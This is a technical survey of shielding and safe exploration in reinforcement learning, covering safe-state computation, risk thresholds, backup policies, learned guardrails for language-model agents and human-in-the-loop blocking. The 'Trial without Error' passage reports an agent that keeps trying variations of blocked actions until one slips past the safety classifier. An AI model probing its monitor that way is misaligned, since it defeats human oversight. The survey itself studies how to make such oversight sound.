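Papers on shielding in reinforcement learning usually cite Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) as its origin. Their *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* built shields from safety rules written in a temporal logic, for problems with discrete states and actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a survey in Communications of the ACM, traces the idea back a few more years to shields for reactive systems, which are programs that continually respond to their surroundings.

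### Listing the allowed actions

The basic method has four steps:

1. Model the environment, keeping only the features that matter for safety.
2. Compute the safe states by working backwards from the forbidden ones, as described earlier.
3. For each safe state, list the actions whose possible outcomes are all safe states.
4. While the agent runs, look up its current state and let it take only the listed actions.

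The first step can make the model much smaller. For a shield that keeps a drone from crashing into buildings, the model doesn't need to include the temperature or the drone's destination. Könighofer and colleagues report that shields can handle models with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. Leaving out the destination also lets the same shield work if the goal or the reward changes.

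For the robot on the ledge, the lists are short.

| State | Allowed in case A | Allowed in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge | take the detour, wait | wait |
| Middle of the bridge | nothing | nothing |

The empty lists for the bridge do no harm, because a robot that starts on the ledge and obeys the shield never gets there.

A shield that allowed only waiting would also be safe in case A, but it would block the detour unnecessarily. A shield is least restrictive if it blocks an action only when allowing that action would make safety impossible to guarantee. The shield in the table has this property. If an action might lead to an unsafe state, no policy can guarantee safety from there, so every correct shield has to block the action. If all of an action's outcomes are safe states, the agent will still have an allowed action afterwards, so the shield doesn't need to block it.

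A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision", but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the robot's camera shows a closed detour as open, the shield will let the robot take it.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces it if it's unsafe. In case A, a robot with a pre-shield chooses between the detour and waiting. A robot with a post-shield can propose the bridge, but the shield will replace that with another action.

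A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several standard algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but it can lead the algorithm to credit a reward to the wrong action. Suppose the robot proposes the bridge, the shield sends it along the detour, and it reaches the gate. If the algorithm credits the reward to the bridge, the robot will propose the bridge even more often. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend crediting the action that the agent actually took. This doesn't change how the robot rates the bridge, though, so it may keep proposing the bridge until something else lowers that rating.

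Shielding can also speed up learning, because the agent spends no time on actions that end in disaster. In one of the survey's demonstrations, a drone had to deliver a package while avoiding buildings and a second drone. The shield assumed the second drone was trying to cause a collision. The shielded drone never crashed and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed, although the unshielded drone eventually earned a similar reward.

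An algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary Markov decision processes will still converge behind a fixed shield, because the environment and the shield together form another such process. But the agent learns a policy for that combined process, so removing the shield after training could be dangerous. The drone in the demonstration, for example, had little reason to learn how to avoid the other drone.

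### Thresholds on the risk of an action

Many environments have no useful actions that are completely safe. A probabilistic shield computes a risk for each action and allows those at or below a threshold δ. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′), summed over the next states s′,

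where m(s′) is the lowest probability of entering a forbidden state that any policy can achieve from s′. In case B, the risks are as follows.

| State | Action | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge | wait | 0 |
| Ledge | step onto the bridge | 9.75% |
| Ledge | enter the flower bed | 100% |
| Middle of the bridge | go on | 5% |
| Middle of the bridge | turn back | 5% |
| Middle of the bridge | wait | 9.75% |

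With a 5% threshold, the shield keeps the robot off the bridge, but with a 10% threshold it blocks only the flower bed. The robot could then walk back and forth on the bridge until it fell in, since every move passes the test. The threshold limits the risk of taking one action and then being as careful as possible, not the total risk for an agent that is never careful.

In their survey, Könighofer and colleagues discuss this problem with a small example in which an agent can take a certain risky action at most once without exceeding a limit of a 10% chance of harm within four steps. Suppose the agent has taken the action unharmed and now tries to take it again. A shield that counts past risks would block the second attempt, but such shields are hard to compute and tend to be overcautious, since they count a risk toward the limit even after it has passed without harm. A shield that banned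 the action altogether would be simple, but in other problems the same approach can block every action even though safe policies exist. Könighofer and colleagues choose a shield that doesn't count past risks, and acknowledge that an agent using it may exceed the limit.

With a risk threshold, there may also be no single least restrictive shield. Suppose a robot has to cross two rivers, each with a harmless detour and a bridge that carries a 5% risk, and the limit for the whole trip is 5%. A shield can allow either bridge, but not both. Neither of these two shields blocks more than it must, but each blocks a bridge that the other allows.

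Designers usually compute risks over a limited number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. If each step carries a constant risk, the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state approaches certainty, so a shield with no time limit could block every action.

In another of the survey's demonstrations, a delivery drone flew between buildings in wind that had a 5% chance of pushing it off course in each cell. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with thresholds of 0, 3% and 5%. The unshielded drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. The 3% and 5% shields let it fly between the buildings, but slightly farther from them, while the shield with a threshold of 0 sent it around them. Drones with the 3% and 5% shields learned faster and earned more reward than drones with no shield or the strictest one.

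Pranger and Könighofer ran similar tests in MiniGrid, a popular library of simple grid worlds, to which they added slippery tiles and hostile agents. In the first test, an agent had to reach a goal beside a pool of lava and had a 10% chance of slipping sideways on certain tiles. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

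In the second test, the agent had to avoid an opponent, and the shield assumed the worst about what the opponent would do. With a threshold of 0, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided being caught. Without a shield, its reward stayed low and the opponent kept catching it.

These tests, each averaged over five runs, favour shielding because a program generates the shield's model directly from the grid world, so the model matches the environment exactly. Designers can't expect such a match outside a simulation. The software also has to store every state individually, which limits it to small problems.

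### When no action passes

The list of allowed actions is never empty if the shield allows only completely safe actions, the agent starts in a safe state, and the model is correct. But a gust of wind that the model leaves out could blow the robot onto the bridge, where the shield allows no actions.

With a probabilistic shield, the list of allowed actions can become empty even if the model is correct. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of leading to a state where the lowest possible risk is 60%, and is otherwise harmless. Its risk is 3%, so it passes a 5% threshold. But if the agent ends up in that state, every action available there exceeds the threshold.

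Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirement if no safe action exists, or defining a fallback such as braking, landing or taking the safest available action. Pranger and Könighofer's shields choose the safest action when none meets the threshold. This is better than reporting an error and leaving the robot where it is, but in case C it sends the robot over the bridge, because the bridge has a risk of 9.75% while waiting and entering the flower bed both have a risk of 100%. As we saw earlier, the flower bed is probably the better choice.

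The shield gets this wrong because it treats all forbidden states alike. A designer could instead compute one shield for the river and another for the flowers, and drop the one for the flowers if no action passes both. In case C, the river shield then allows only entering the flower bed. When no action is safe, the shield needs a ranking of harms like those used in minimum-violation planning.

### Learning the probabilities behind a shield

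A probabilistic shield requires the probability of each outcome, but a learning agent often starts without them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. On the ledge, the robot would know that it might fall off the bridge but not that the chance is 5%.

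As the agent acts, the method counts the outcomes and keeps a range of plausible values for each probability. If the counts so far put an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, a robust shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield assumes 10% and allows it. In the standard setting, the method updates its estimates and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

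If a robust shield blocks the bridge because too little is known about it, the robot never collects the data that might show the bridge to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues address this by letting the agent explore outside the shield. In 5% of steps, it picks at random from all available actions, including those the shield would block. In two of their five test environments, agents that explored only within the shield missed better routes. But the random steps mean the method can't guarantee safety during training.

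The standard shield allows an action if the agent can still keep its risk over the next 100 steps to 5% or less. If no action passes, it allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. In most test environments, the agent caused about as many violations during training with this shield as with one that used the true probabilities.

After training, agents with a shield were safer but earned less reward. In one task, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, which may pull it in. Without a shield, the final policy earned an average of 30.35 but was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. A shield given the true probabilities reduced unsafe episodes to 4.5% and the average reward to 19.86. With the adaptive shield, roughly 4% of episodes were unsafe, but the average reward was only 8.27. Most of the drop from 19.86 to 8.27 came from not having the probabilities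 in advance.

The number of steps the shield looks ahead also has a large effect. The table gives the average reward and the chance of an unsafe episode for the gravity task and for a task where the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one.

| Steps ahead | Gravity well | Two roads |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61, 47.1% unsafe | 9.57, 40.1% unsafe |
| 50 | 19.36, 13.2% | 9.57, 40.1% |
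| 100 | 8.27, 4.0% | 5.12, 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24, 1.5% | 5.12, 0.0% |

Given the two roads, the agent took the risky one whether it looked 6 or 75 steps ahead. A designer who tried only these shorter settings might conclude that the lookahead doesn't matter.

In a third task, avoiding another aircraft, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The other aircraft moves at random, so its behaviour takes a lot of data to learn, and the shield mostly had to use its fallback. The agent also found an imperfect route early on and used it often, so the robust shield had good data about that route and rated it safer than routes the agent had barely tried. The shield then kept the agent on that route even if a safer one existed.

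Updating the shield more often doesn't reliably help. In a task where an ant has to walk round a predator, updating every 250 episodes gave an average reward of −10.74 and 9.7% unsafe episodes, while updating every 1,500 gave 6.17 and 3.7%. Each update changes which actions the agent may take, so the agent has to adapt its policy as if the environment had changed.

### RECREG and its backup policy

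A shield can hand control to a complete backup policy instead of choosing the least risky action one step at a time. The RECREG method of Goodall and Belardinelli, whose risk allowances we discussed earlier, trains the backup policy alongside a task policy that is trained to maximize reward. The backup policy is trained only to minimize the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. Its objective counts a violation at step 500 as much as one at step 1, which avoids the distortion that discounting usually causes.

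RECREG evaluates a proposed action by the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy. An earlier method, Recovery RL, also has a task policy and a recovery policy, but it evaluates an action by the risk of taking it and then continuing with the agent's current mixture of the two. If the task policy is unsafe, Recovery RL rates walking along the river bank as dangerous, because the robot will probably make a mistake there later. RECREG allows the walk if the backup policy could bring the robot back safely. As the backup policy improves, the shield allows more actions without becoming less safe.

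RECREG also stops the task policy from repeatedly proposing the same blocked action. Whenever the shield rejects an action, the learning algorithm sets the target for that action's value to zero. Under the theory's assumption that rewards are never negative, no action can be worth less than a blocked one.

The method has three modes. The exact mode uses the true probabilities to compute the risks before learning starts. The model-based mode estimates the probabilities from observed outcomes. The model-free mode learns the risk of each action directly.

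Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee for the whole run holds however reckless the task policy is. It requires the shield to evaluate the risks correctly, in addition to the conditions on the backup policy and the allowances described earlier. These conditions leave out the backup policy's own risk while it is in control, so a designer should subtract that risk from the budget too.

The other modes also rely on the earlier assumption that any excessive risk shows up within some finite number of steps, H. In the model-based mode, the agent must also have tried every action in every state at least on the order of

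(H/ε′)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ)

times, where ε′ is the permitted error in the risk estimate, δ is the permitted chance that the estimate is wrong, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With H = 10, an error of 1% and only 100 states, the first two factors alone come to 100 million. This is a worst-case figure, and the agent may learn enough much sooner. But "every action" includes the ones that the shield is supposed to block, so the robot would have to step onto the bridge, and sometimes fall, many times before the guarantee applied. Only the exact mode promises safety from the first episode.

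Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with eight other learners on small problems. These included Q-learning (a standard algorithm) with a fixed penalty for violations, and CPO, which limits expected cost. Each entry gives the average reward and the share of safe episodes at the end of training.

| Task and required safety | RECREG | RECREG, model-based | Q-learning with penalty | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
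| MediaStreaming, 96% | −21.7, 96.1% | −22.9, 98.5% | −22.3, 97.5% | −23.2, 95.7% |
| BridgeCrossing, 95% | 0.998, 99.8% | 0.997, 99.8% | 0.998, 99.8% | 0.000, 98.2% |
| BridgeCrossingV2, 99% | 0.665, 99.5% | 0.681, 98.5% | 0.414, 98.5% | 0.591, 99.3% |
| ColourWorld, 95% | 0.911, 99.6% | 0.706, 98.0% | 1.000, 99.8% | 1.000, 96.9% |

RECREG (first column) met the requirement on all four tasks. CPO was safe on BridgeCrossing but earned no reward. The simple penalty matched RECREG on that task and beat it on ColourWorld, so RECREG's advantage is its consistency across tasks. The differences on BridgeCrossingV2 are too uncertain to mean much.

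Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RECREG's exact mode with ProbShield, which also knows the true probabilities. RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks, including 26.3 against 19.0 on one. On MediaStreaming, RECREG was safe in 95.1% of episodes when the requirement was 96%, which they attribute to measurement error.

For image-based problems, they combined RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains on imagined experience. In Seaquest, with the 30-step surfacing rule described earlier, the violation rate fell from 0.179% without a shield to 0.025% with RECREG. The average score rose from 2,440 to 2,700, but with only five runs each, this could be chance. In a navigation task with a simulated robot, RECREG cut the violation rate from 18.8% to 2.1%, but also cut the reward from 20.6 to 7.9.

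The theorem doesn't cover these larger tests. They allowed a 1% risk at every step, and a game of Seaquest can last 27,000 steps. The allowed risks could therefore add up to 270, but a limit on the total is meaningful only if it is below 1.

### Safe but no closer to the goal

A shield keeps an agent out of forbidden states but does not guarantee that it reaches the goal. Suppose the robot in case A keeps proposing to cross the bridge, and a post-shield replaces each proposal with waiting. The robot will stay on the ledge forever even though the detour is open, and the shield's guarantee will still hold.

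A shield can at least keep the goal within reach by also blocking moves into dead ends. For example, it can stop a drone from using the battery charge it needs to get to its destination. Könighofer and colleagues note that this can be enough if the agent keeps trying allowed actions at random, because it will eventually take the ones that lead to the goal. Without such an assumption, the shield has to force the agent to move at some point, and it's hard to say when. A robot that has waited for ten steps might have been about to leave on its own. One proposal is to assign a penalty to each intervention and each violation, and let the shield minimize the total.

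Choosing better replacement actions also helps. Model predictive shielding uses simulation in the fail-safe loop from the previous section to check that a backup policy, such as braking to a halt, would still work after the proposed action. It suits robots with continuous motion because it doesn't require computing all the safe states in advance. But when the shield rejects an action, the agent follows the backup policy, which doesn't take the goal into account.

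Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting loss recovery regret. In a state s where the backup policy takes over, the loss is

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, b),

where V\*(s) is the best total reward available from s and Q\*(s, b) is the best total available after the backup action b. Recovery regret is the average loss over the states the agent visits, counting states where the backup policy isn't needed as 0. Suppose the robot in case A loses 1 point per step and the detour takes three steps. The best total is −3, or −4 if the robot waits first, so each wait costs 1 point.

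Their method, DMPS, looks for a better action before it resorts to the backup policy. A planner searches for the n actions, plus a final one, that maximize

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and Q is the agent's own estimate of the reward beyond the end of the plan. The planner considers only plans in which the backup policy could safely take over at every state along the way. The agent takes the first action of the best plan and then starts the process again. If the planner finds nothing, the backup policy takes over, so the method is as safe as the original.

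The agent also learns from each intervention, because the algorithm records a large penalty for the rejected action and the actual reward for the planner's replacement.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with enough search, a bound on recovery regret shrinks in proportion to γⁿ. With γ = 0.99 and the five-step plans used in the experiments, γⁿ is still about 0.95, so the theorem alone doesn't explain good results from such short plans. The results depend heavily on how well the agent estimates the reward beyond those five steps.

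DMPS was tested on 13 simulated tasks. In the hardest ones, the goal lies inside two rotating circular walls, and the agent must pass through a small opening in each. The table compares DMPS with ordinary model predictive shielding (MPS) on four of the tasks with moving obstacles.

| Task and type of robot | MPS: interventions per episode | DMPS: interventions per episode | MPS: reward | DMPS: reward |
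|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wall, free acceleration | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two walls, two driven wheels | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Two thick walls, free acceleration | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles, two driven wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |

With the thick walls, most agents trained with MPS never got past the outer wall. Each time they tried to enter the opening, the backup policy pushed them away. In many tasks, more training made this worse, because the agents headed more directly for the goal and triggered the shield more often. Under DMPS, the planner took the agents through the openings, and they learned to get through with much less help.

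Three methods that use penalties or cost limits instead of a shield ended with negative rewards on all the tasks with moving obstacles, because they learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles. Getting stuck is therefore a problem for cautious learners in general, not only those with shields.

DMPS requires a perfect model in which each action has exactly one outcome, so it can't handle the 5% risk on the bridge. Planning also took an average of 0.4 seconds per step when the shield intervened, long enough for a drone flying at 10 metres per second to travel 4 metres. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to reduce the planning time considerably.

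*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to grid worlds. The Dyna-Q algorithm learns from both real and simulated experience. The shield simulates safe actions a few steps ahead and uses the results to update the agent's estimate of each action's value, so the agent can choose the safe action that best serves the goal. Neither method can help in case B, where waiting is the only safe action.

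### Replacing refusal in language-model agents

Many guardrails for language models work like a very simple post-shield. A classifier checks the model's output, and if it looks harmful, the system refuses to continue. Refusing is usually as safe as waiting on the ledge in case B if the agent only answers questions, but for an agent that acts in the world, it can be more like waiting in case C. For example, if a purchasing agent has ordered more stock than its owner can pay for, it ought to cancel the order, but refusing to act leaves the order in place.

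*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) therefore proposes guardrails that replace a dangerous action with one from a learned fallback policy. A monitor predicts whether the agent's current course will lead to harm, and if so, the fallback policy steers the agent away from it. The paper compares this approach with guardrails that only flag and block, using simulated driving and online commerce, where the harms included collisions and bankruptcy. The same guardrail can be put around different language models. But because both the monitor and the fallback policy are learned, the guardrail lacks the formal guarantee of a shield computed from a correct model. If the monitor misses a danger, the fallback policy is not activated.

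## Safe exploration: learning without entering forbidden states

A shield is only as reliable as its information about which states are forbidden and where each action may lead. An agent without this information can't safely get it by trying everything, because some trials would cause the accidents it should avoid. For example, the robot on the ledge would have to fall to estimate its 5% chance of falling.

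The agent may not know the labels (which states are forbidden) or the dynamics (what its actions will do). Without the labels, it can predict that a route crosses the flower bed but not that the flowers are forbidden. Without the dynamics, it may know that the river is forbidden but not that the bridge is slippery. It could get the labels from a complete list of forbidden states and the dynamics from an accurate simulator, but neither source would provide both.

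Safety during training also differs from safety of the final policy. A drone can crash a thousand times in a simulator and end up with an excellent policy, but a drone that learns above a real street has to be safe from its first flight. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* that constrained policy optimization builds safety into the policy updates and typically limits expected or cumulative cost, as a CMDP does. An agent can keep its expected cost within such a limit throughout training and still fall into the river in some runs.

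An action that nobody has tried or described could lead to any state, including a forbidden one. Every method of safe exploration therefore needs some further assumption, such as that the agent knows a way back or can ask a person.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

Many learning algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. No mistake is then permanent, so the agent can head for the states it has visited least. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that most physical systems would break long before such an agent had finished exploring. They wanted exploring agents to avoid states they couldn't return from, as a careful skier avoids a valley that has no lift.

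Their test imagines that someone recalls the agent at a random time T. The exploring policy is safe at level q if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets home from S_T) ≥ q,

where S_T is the state the agent is in when the recall comes. The probability includes the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings, which it represents by giving each possible model a probability.

This requirement, returnability, protects the agent from dead ends but not from every forbidden state. For example, a robot that tramples the flowers and then returns home still meets the requirement. Moldovan and Abbeel note that a designer can add a separate limit on the probability of leaving a given set of permitted states.

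They also explain why some simpler tests don't work. One is to check that a way home exists in every possible model. Suppose the robot jumps down into a courtyard with two exits, one leading home and the other into the river, and it doesn't know which is which. A way home exists in either case, so the jump passes the test, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing the right exit.

Another approach is to average the models and plan with the averaged model. Suppose the way home leads through a gate whose latch either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, the latch opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying gets home with probability 1. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

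Deciding whether any policy passes the correct test is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter test that is easier to compute. They plan with the averaged model but add a penalty for uncertainty to each action,

σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′) − E[P(s′)])], summed over the next states s′,

where P(s′) is the unknown probability of moving to s′ and E is the average over the possible models. For the latch, each of the two outcomes (open and shut) has an average probability of 0.5 and a true probability of 0 or 1. Each therefore contributes 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25, and every attempt has a penalty of −0.5. The cautious estimate v of the chance of getting home satisfies

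v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5v,

so v is 0, although the true chance is 50%. Half the penalty would have given exactly 50%. Moldovan and Abbeel likewise found in their grid experiments that the penalty was twice as large as it needed to be.

The agent then repeats four steps:

1. Update the probabilities of the models with the latest observations, and treat the current state as home.
2. Find the best return policy and the cautious chance of getting home from each state.
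3. Choose the exploring policy that promises to reveal the most, among those whose average chance of return is at least q.
4. Take one action.

They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real height data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could only climb slopes of up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much each version reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured by entropy, in 15,000 steps.

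| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. So did a version that required a 98% chance of return but computed it from the averaged model without the penalty.

These percentages apply to each plan, not to the whole trip. The rover replans at every step with its current position as home, which resets its allowance for risk, so the total risk can grow far beyond that allowance.

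### Growing a safe set outwards

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) studies an agent that knows where its actions lead but not which states are forbidden. Each state s has an unknown safety value r(s), and the state is forbidden if r(s) is below a threshold h. The agent starts with a small set of states it knows to be safe, and can take noisy measurements of r(s) in the states it visits.

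To judge a state before visiting it, the agent assumes that safety values change gradually, by at most L per unit of distance. It also uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that combines the measurements into a range of plausible values for every state. If l(s′) is the lowest plausible value of a state s′ in the current set, the agent accepts the value of another state s when

l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

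The agent may enter s only if it can also reach s in one step from the current set and return to that set through states whose values it has accepted.

Suppose a robot explores a row of squares one metre apart along a river bank. The safety value is the height of the ground above the water, which must be at least 10 cm and changes by at most 5 cm per metre. The drop from square 2 to square 3 is too steep for the robot to climb back up, but it could go on to square 4, where a ramp leads back to square 2.

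| Square measured | Lowest plausible height | Squares accepted by height | Square added to the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 cm | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 cm | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 cm | 3 | none |
| 2, after more measurements | 20 cm | 3 and 4 | 3 |

After the first measurement, square 2 must be at least 22 − 2 × 5 = 12 cm high, but the robot has to add square 1 before it can get there. After the third measurement, square 3 is high enough and only one step away. The robot still stays out, because its only way back leads through square 4, which could be as low as 16 − 2 × 5 = 6 cm. More measurements of square 2 narrow the range of plausible heights and raise the minimum for square 4 to 10 cm. The robot can then enter square 3 because it has a safe way back.

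The SafeMDP algorithm looks for states in the safe set where a favourable measurement would let it expand the set. It then takes the shortest safe route to the one it is least certain about and measures there.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with a probability the designer chooses, SafeMDP never enters a state whose safety value is below h. With the same probability, it finds every state it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, after finitely many measurements. The proof requires the starting set to be safe and connected, and the safety values to be as smooth as the agent assumes. A rotten plank between two sound ones breaks the smoothness assumption, and the robot could step on it after rating it safe with high confidence. The algorithm may also never reach a safe meadow if every route to it crosses forbidden ground.

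In a test, the SafeMDP algorithm guided a simulated rover through a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 rounds of measurement, the rover explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. It got stuck when using a version of the algorithm that ignored the need to return. With a version that ignored the slope limit, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also led to an unsafe move.

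The theorem doesn't cover this run, because the rover used much looser settings. To guarantee safety over all rounds together, the theorem requires a range of plausible values that extends √β standard deviations either side of the estimate, with

β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ),

where t is the number of measurements, δ is the allowed probability of failure, B limits how irregular the safety values can be, and γ measures how much information t measurements could provide. With t = 525 and δ = 5%, the range would extend more than 400 standard deviations either side, even if γ were only 1. The rover used β = 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations. With the theorem's settings it might never have left its starting area.

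### Certifying a set before using it

Hashimoto and his co-authors study the opposite case, in which the agent knows which states are forbidden but not where its actions lead. They assume a linear MDP, in which the designer supplies a list of numerical features for each state and action, and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features, so the agent has to learn only the weights.

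The aim is to find a set of permitted states from each of which some policy keeps the agent inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The agent searches for one by elimination:

1. Start with all the permitted states. Give a score of 1 to being inside the set after N steps and 0 to being outside.
2. Work back one step at a time. In each state, estimate from the data the expected next score of every action, subtract a margin for uncertainty, and keep the highest result.
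3. Remove every state whose final score is below 1 − ε, and repeat until no more states drop out.

The margin is large where data are scarce. Suppose N is 1, ε is 5%, and the best action in some state has an estimated 98% chance of keeping the agent in the set. A margin of 2 percentage points keeps the state in the set, but a margin of 10 removes it until the agent has more data.

A set chosen this way may look safe partly because of chance patterns in the data. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore have the agent use one body of data to propose a larger set, then test that set once on fresh data from independent runs. The agent keeps using its old set until a new one passes.

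The test guarantees that, with probability at least η, the proposed set is either safe in the sense above or fails. This doesn't mean a set that passes is safe with probability η. For example, if η is 95% and an agent proposes a thousand sets, all unsafe, about fifty could pass even though none is safe. Each new proposal also needs fresh data.

The certificate covers only N steps at a time, so the risk still builds up over longer runs. It doesn't cover harm done while collecting its data. The agent also needs a small safe set to start from.

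The experiment used a version of MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to get out. The car had to stay within limits on position and speed. A shield based on the current set corrected the actions of two standard learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA. Each version had 30 runs.

| Version | Runs with no violation during training | Runs that reached the goal |
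|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 | 23 |
| DQN with shield | 30 | 28 |
| SARSA | 9 | 23 |
| SARSA with shield | 30 | 20 |

SARSA may have reached the goal less often with the shield because the car needs speed to climb out, and the shield restricts it near the limits. Thirty runs without a violation are encouraging but compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the margin by hand instead of using the level their theory requires, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept. The method also needs a grid over the state space, which limits it to problems with few variables.

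### Human blockers and the price of labels

A person can often recognize a dangerous action even when no formula for identifying it is available. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a reinforcement learning agent play Atari games and block any action that would cause a catastrophe, as defined for each game. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking.

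When the catastrophes were easy to recognize, blocking actions with a classifier prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. When they were more complex, it prevented only some, because the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. An agent that would gain reward from a blocked action keeps trying variations, and one of them may get through.

They also concluded that the scheme would need an infeasible amount of human labour in harder environments. Suppose the classifier needs 1,000 examples of dangerous actions, one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the person spends half a second checking each action. To collect the examples, the person must check a million actions, which takes about 139 hours. As the agent becomes more careful, dangerous actions become rarer and each new example takes longer to find.

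In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) needed far fewer labels because they looked for irreversible states, such as those after a robot arm has knocked an object off the table. Once the agent enters such a state, every later state is also irreversible until someone steps in. The labels along a run therefore change only once, and a person can find the change by labelling the middle state, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. A run of 1,000 states takes about 10 labels.

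The agent uses the labels to learn which states to avoid, and it calls for help if it enters one anyway. In simulated control tasks, this approach needed fewer interventions than existing methods. But the agent still has to get stuck several times to learn what being stuck looks like. That is acceptable if a person can put the object back on the table, but the method would be no use beside the river.

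### Why trying everything is fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under one natural formalization, even a better learning algorithm cannot both explore thoroughly and survive without such help.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the difference between the best value available from its current position and the value of its own policy shrinks to zero with probability 1. This standard doesn't penalize past mistakes. A robot in the river meets it because nothing it could do there would be better.

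The result assumes that the class contains every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate to any desired precision. It also assumes that the agent's actual environment contains no "heaven", meaning a course of action that earns nearly the maximum reward forever.

Under these assumptions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible once the agent will never again have a recognizable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and his co-authors call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer do itself any harm.

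The proof works as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely often, say 1,000 times, although the opportunity keeps coming up.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical except that the 1,001st attempt brings the maximum reward for ever. A computer can calculate its probabilities, so it belongs to the class.
3. The agent sees exactly the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never makes the 1,001st attempt. It is therefore not optimal in the second environment.
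4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up.
5. If one of them destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

A similar result holds for agents that become optimal only on average over time. The theorem covers every asymptotically optimal agent, regardless of how it schedules its exploration.

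The argument depends heavily on how broad the class of worlds is. A designer who can rule out the world in which the 1,001st leap into the river leads to heaven doesn't need an agent that keeps leaping. The theorem is therefore better read as an objection to this standard of optimality than as a prediction about any particular robot. It matters most for very general agents, whose designers can rule out little in advance.

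An agent may lose very little by giving up the standard. In an example from the same paper, an agent chooses repeatedly between an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an untested one. The untested action has a 50% chance of never giving a reward. Otherwise it gives nothing until some unknown time, probably early on, and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward drops below 1%, and another try is worth at most about 0.46. A sensible agent then stops trying it, even though it may miss the higher reward forever.

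### Leaving exploration to a mentor

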